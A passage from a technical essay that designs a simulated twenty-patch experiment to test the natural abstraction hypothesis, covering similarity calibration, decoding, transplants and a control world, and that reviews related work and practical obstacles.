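The similarity scores need null calibration, but we can't tell from their size whether the networks share $S$. Suppose network A represents $S$ and the private coins of its ten patches in separate units of equal variance, and network B does the same for the other ten patches. Their CKA is $1/11$, or 0.09. If both networks triple the activations of their $S$ unit, their CKA rises to $81/91$, or 0.89.

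The researcher would therefore also fit predictors for $S$ and for each private coin, and test them on new scenes and on untrained networks. The predictors should include a linear one and a small nonlinear one, both chosen in advance. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that one method of training on related views recovers a world's variables up to a linear map if those variables are Gaussian. Within the class of worlds the paper considers, no other distribution gives this guarantee. The coins are binary, not Gaussian, so a failure of the linear predictor alone wouldn't show that a network lacks $S$.

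The researcher should give some pairs of networks the same ten patches, so that private details can also make the networks similar. To test whether they do, the researcher can show one network a scene and the other a new scene with the same $S$ but freshly drawn private coins and pixels. Any remaining similarity must come from $S$. The researcher can also keep the private coins and redraw $S$ to measure the similarity that comes from private details.

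Correlations need a separate test. In one version of the training data, $N_1$ could have the same bias as $S$ in 90% of scenes. The test scenes would draw the two independently, which would show whether a network had learned to use $N_1$ in place of $S$. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) runs a similar test with language models. It generates text with known concepts, increases the correlation between pairs of them, and checks whether feature-extraction methods find the real concept or the one correlated with it.

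### Changing $S$ inside a network

Next, the researcher looks for the directions that encode $S$ in each network and replaces the values along them with those from a scene with the opposite $S$. In a network trained on prediction, the expected share of matching pairs in the hidden left-hand texture should change from 60% to 40%. In a network trained on compression, the guesses for the left-hand textures should change in the same way, while those for the private textures should not change. The researcher then repeats the replacement between networks, using a linear map to convert one network's values for use in another, with untrained networks as a control.

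A transplant could succeed by using directions that the network doesn't normally use. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) warns about this and tests separately whether a compact state is sufficient, whether it can control later computation, and whether the unmodified model uses it. A simple test for the twenty-patch world is to change $S$ in the picture while holding the chosen directions at their old values. If the prediction stays the same, the network normally gets its information about $S$ through those directions.

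### A control world without redundancy

The control world gives each patch its own left-hand coin, $S_1$ to $S_{20}$. Each patch has the same statistics as before, but the patches share no variables. Networks that see different patches should therefore score no better than chance, whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. A higher score would point to a mistake in the experiment, such as the simulator reusing random numbers.

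In this world, networks trained on compression can save 29 bits on each of 20 coins. If redundancy was the reason they favoured $S$, their preference for its side of the picture should disappear. Two networks given the same patches may still have a high similarity score, which would directly show agreement without redundancy between patches.

The table compares three explanations for agreement between networks. Its rows on decoding and transplants concern networks trained on compression, prediction or matching.

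| Measurement | Natural abstraction | Shared data or similar learners | Geometric agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated similarity, different patches | Above chance across designs | Above chance mainly between similar designs | Above chance, but as high in untrained networks |
| Decoding $S$ | Works across designs | Works only in some designs | Works no better than in untrained networks |
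| Private coins as the compression layer narrows | Lost before $S$ in every design | Order of loss depends on the design | No prediction |
| Same patches, private coins and pixels redrawn for one network | The part due to $S$ remains | Similarity mostly disappears between different designs | Similarity disappears with the match in pixels |
| Transplanting $S$ | Same effect across designs | Same effect only between similar designs | No consistent effect |
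| Compression in the control world | Preference for the side that had $S$ disappears | Any preference due to design remains | Similarity between networks with the same patches remains |

Each of these explanations can be partly true, so the results may be mixed. A low similarity score wouldn't count against the hypothesis if the other tests found $S$. The most damaging result would be that networks that compress well keep $S$ no more often than a private coin, even when $S$ affects all ten patches. It would be nearly as damaging if only one architecture kept $S$, or if networks favoured the same side just as strongly in the control world. If predictors recovered $S$ everywhere but the networks rarely used it, the hypothesis would hold only as a claim about what networks contain.

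Success would show that redundancy can make different learners converge, but not that photographs, language or molecules contain variables as cleanly redundant as $S$.

### Related experiments

A reader on LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on natural abstractions appears, proposed a different experiment in response to one of Wentworth's posts. A network would take inputs such as cat pictures or simulated magnets and output a latent variable. The training loss would measure how far the parts of the input are from being independent given the latent, plus a penalty on how much information the latent contains. Researchers could then compare the latent with what other networks or human scientists find. They could also attach a second network to the latent and test how well the combination handles ordinary tasks.

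This approach could suggest candidate latents for data whose latents nobody knows, which a simulator with built-in latents can't do. But the loss rewards the network for finding a mediator, so finding one isn't evidence of convergence. That evidence would have to come from ordinary networks. The reader expected ordinary networks to match the latent only if they had to solve several tasks, because a single task may need few of the system's abstractions.

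Wentworth tested the environmental half of the hypothesis in 2021, without any learners. The simulation in *Computing Natural Abstractions* has 50,000 Gaussian variables spread over a plane, each a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus noise. Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables and computed the singular values of the covariance matrix between them, which show how many separate combinations of variables the two share. The first three were about 599,000, 122 and 0.19. Wentworth judged that at most seven of the values, and probably about three, were more than rounding error.

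About three numbers could therefore summarise nearly all the information that one neighbourhood contains about the other. When Wentworth replaced the second neighbourhood with a third, the two most important parts of the summary hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.996. The summary also stayed small as the neighbourhood and its boundary grew. This supports the claim that distant parts of such a world share only a few variables. The number of shared variables is less certain, because singular values of a covariance matrix depend on scale, as CKA does. A variable that both neighbourhoods determine exactly could fall below the cut-off if its variance were small enough.

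Other experiments do train networks in worlds with known variables. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai et al., 2024) trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would keep a belief state, which is a set of probabilities for the current hidden state. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's activations recovered a shape that closely matched this fractal.

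A belief state is close to a natural latent but usually isn't one. It mediates between the past and the future of the sequence, because once you know the belief state, the past gives no further information about the future. You can compute it from the past, but you usually can't recover it from the future alone, so it isn't redundant. The experiment shows that a network can learn the geometry of a known mediator, but it doesn't test whether networks are more likely to learn redundant variables than private ones. Looking for belief states in large language models is harder, because features that each cover a different range of one variable can together form a triangle without representing any mixture of beliefs.

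*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) searches for a network's high-level variables without asking an expert to propose them. In a small network trained on a divisibility task, one of the factors it found had an average correlation of 0.80 with a known concept. The correlations for two other concepts were 0.55 and 0.32, and those for the negative controls were at most 0.14. A low correlation is hard to interpret because the network may have solved the task with a different strategy. The paper leaves for future work whether changing the discovered factors reliably changes a network's behaviour.

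None of these experiments measures both a variable's redundancy and its mediation error and then checks whether different trained networks use that variable. There seems to be no published attempt from 2026 either. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) describes a mature research programme as one in which theorems lead to predictions and then to experiments, and says that this "mostly hasn't happened yet".

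### Obstacles outside the simulator

The simulator has a natural division into patches, but a photograph or a text has no such division. Trees of the same species share a leaf shape, while trees in the same garden share soil and weather, so grouping trees by species could give different natural latents from grouping them by garden. Wentworth and Lorell advise using a few large parts, because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, they recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts. Researchers still have to choose where to divide the data, preferably before seeing what the networks have learned.

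Small conditional entropies are also hard to measure. A predictor that recovers a binary variable from one part gives an upper limit on the redundancy error. Showing that this error is below 0.001 bits requires a predictor that makes fewer than about one mistake in 15,000 examples. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 46,000 test examples, even if the predictor makes no mistakes on them. A predictor's failure doesn't show that the error is large, because a better one might succeed. Mediation is harder to establish because it requires showing that no dependence of any kind remains between the parts. In the simulator, both errors can be calculated from the known probabilities.

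The underlying theorem assumes that two agents make identical predictions about the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that near agreement may not be enough. In its example, Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message, Bob is almost certain that the channel's output is unrelated to its input, and each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, and each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

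Some readers of the post replied that agents with slightly different training data are unlikely to differ in this way, and that Alice and Bob hold very different theories of the channel. Wentworth offers a partial repair that constructs the latent by redrawing each part from its distribution given the others, but the proven bound gets looser as the number of parts grows. The post also suggests defining natural latents by the true distribution instead of each agent's beliefs. That would suit the twenty-patch world, where the true distribution is known.

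A variable can also be perfectly redundant but too hard for a network to learn. A comment on *The Plan 2025 Update* points out that training by small steps works poorly when no piece of a solution helps until all the pieces are in place. The standard example is parity, which is whether a certain subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones. If the simulator encoded $S$ as the parity of 50 scattered pixels in each patch, $S$ would be an exact natural latent, but ordinary training would probably never find it. This would count against any version of the hypothesis that relies on redundancy alone and ignores how hard a variable is to compute.

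Large language models raise all of these problems at once. In the comments on the online version of *Natural Latents*, a reader asked how the theory might lead to applications in AI safety. One author, most likely Wentworth since the reply cites Wentworth's research plan, answered that anyone who tries to apply it directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused about natural abstractions", as well as about language and intelligence. Another reader has complained that Wentworth's results stay at the level of random variables and causal diagrams, and asked for any sign that they could identify the abstractions in a real model such as GPT-2. The twenty-patch experiment would show whether the theory predicts what small networks learn when the correct answer is known, but not whether it can identify the abstractions in a model like GPT-2.
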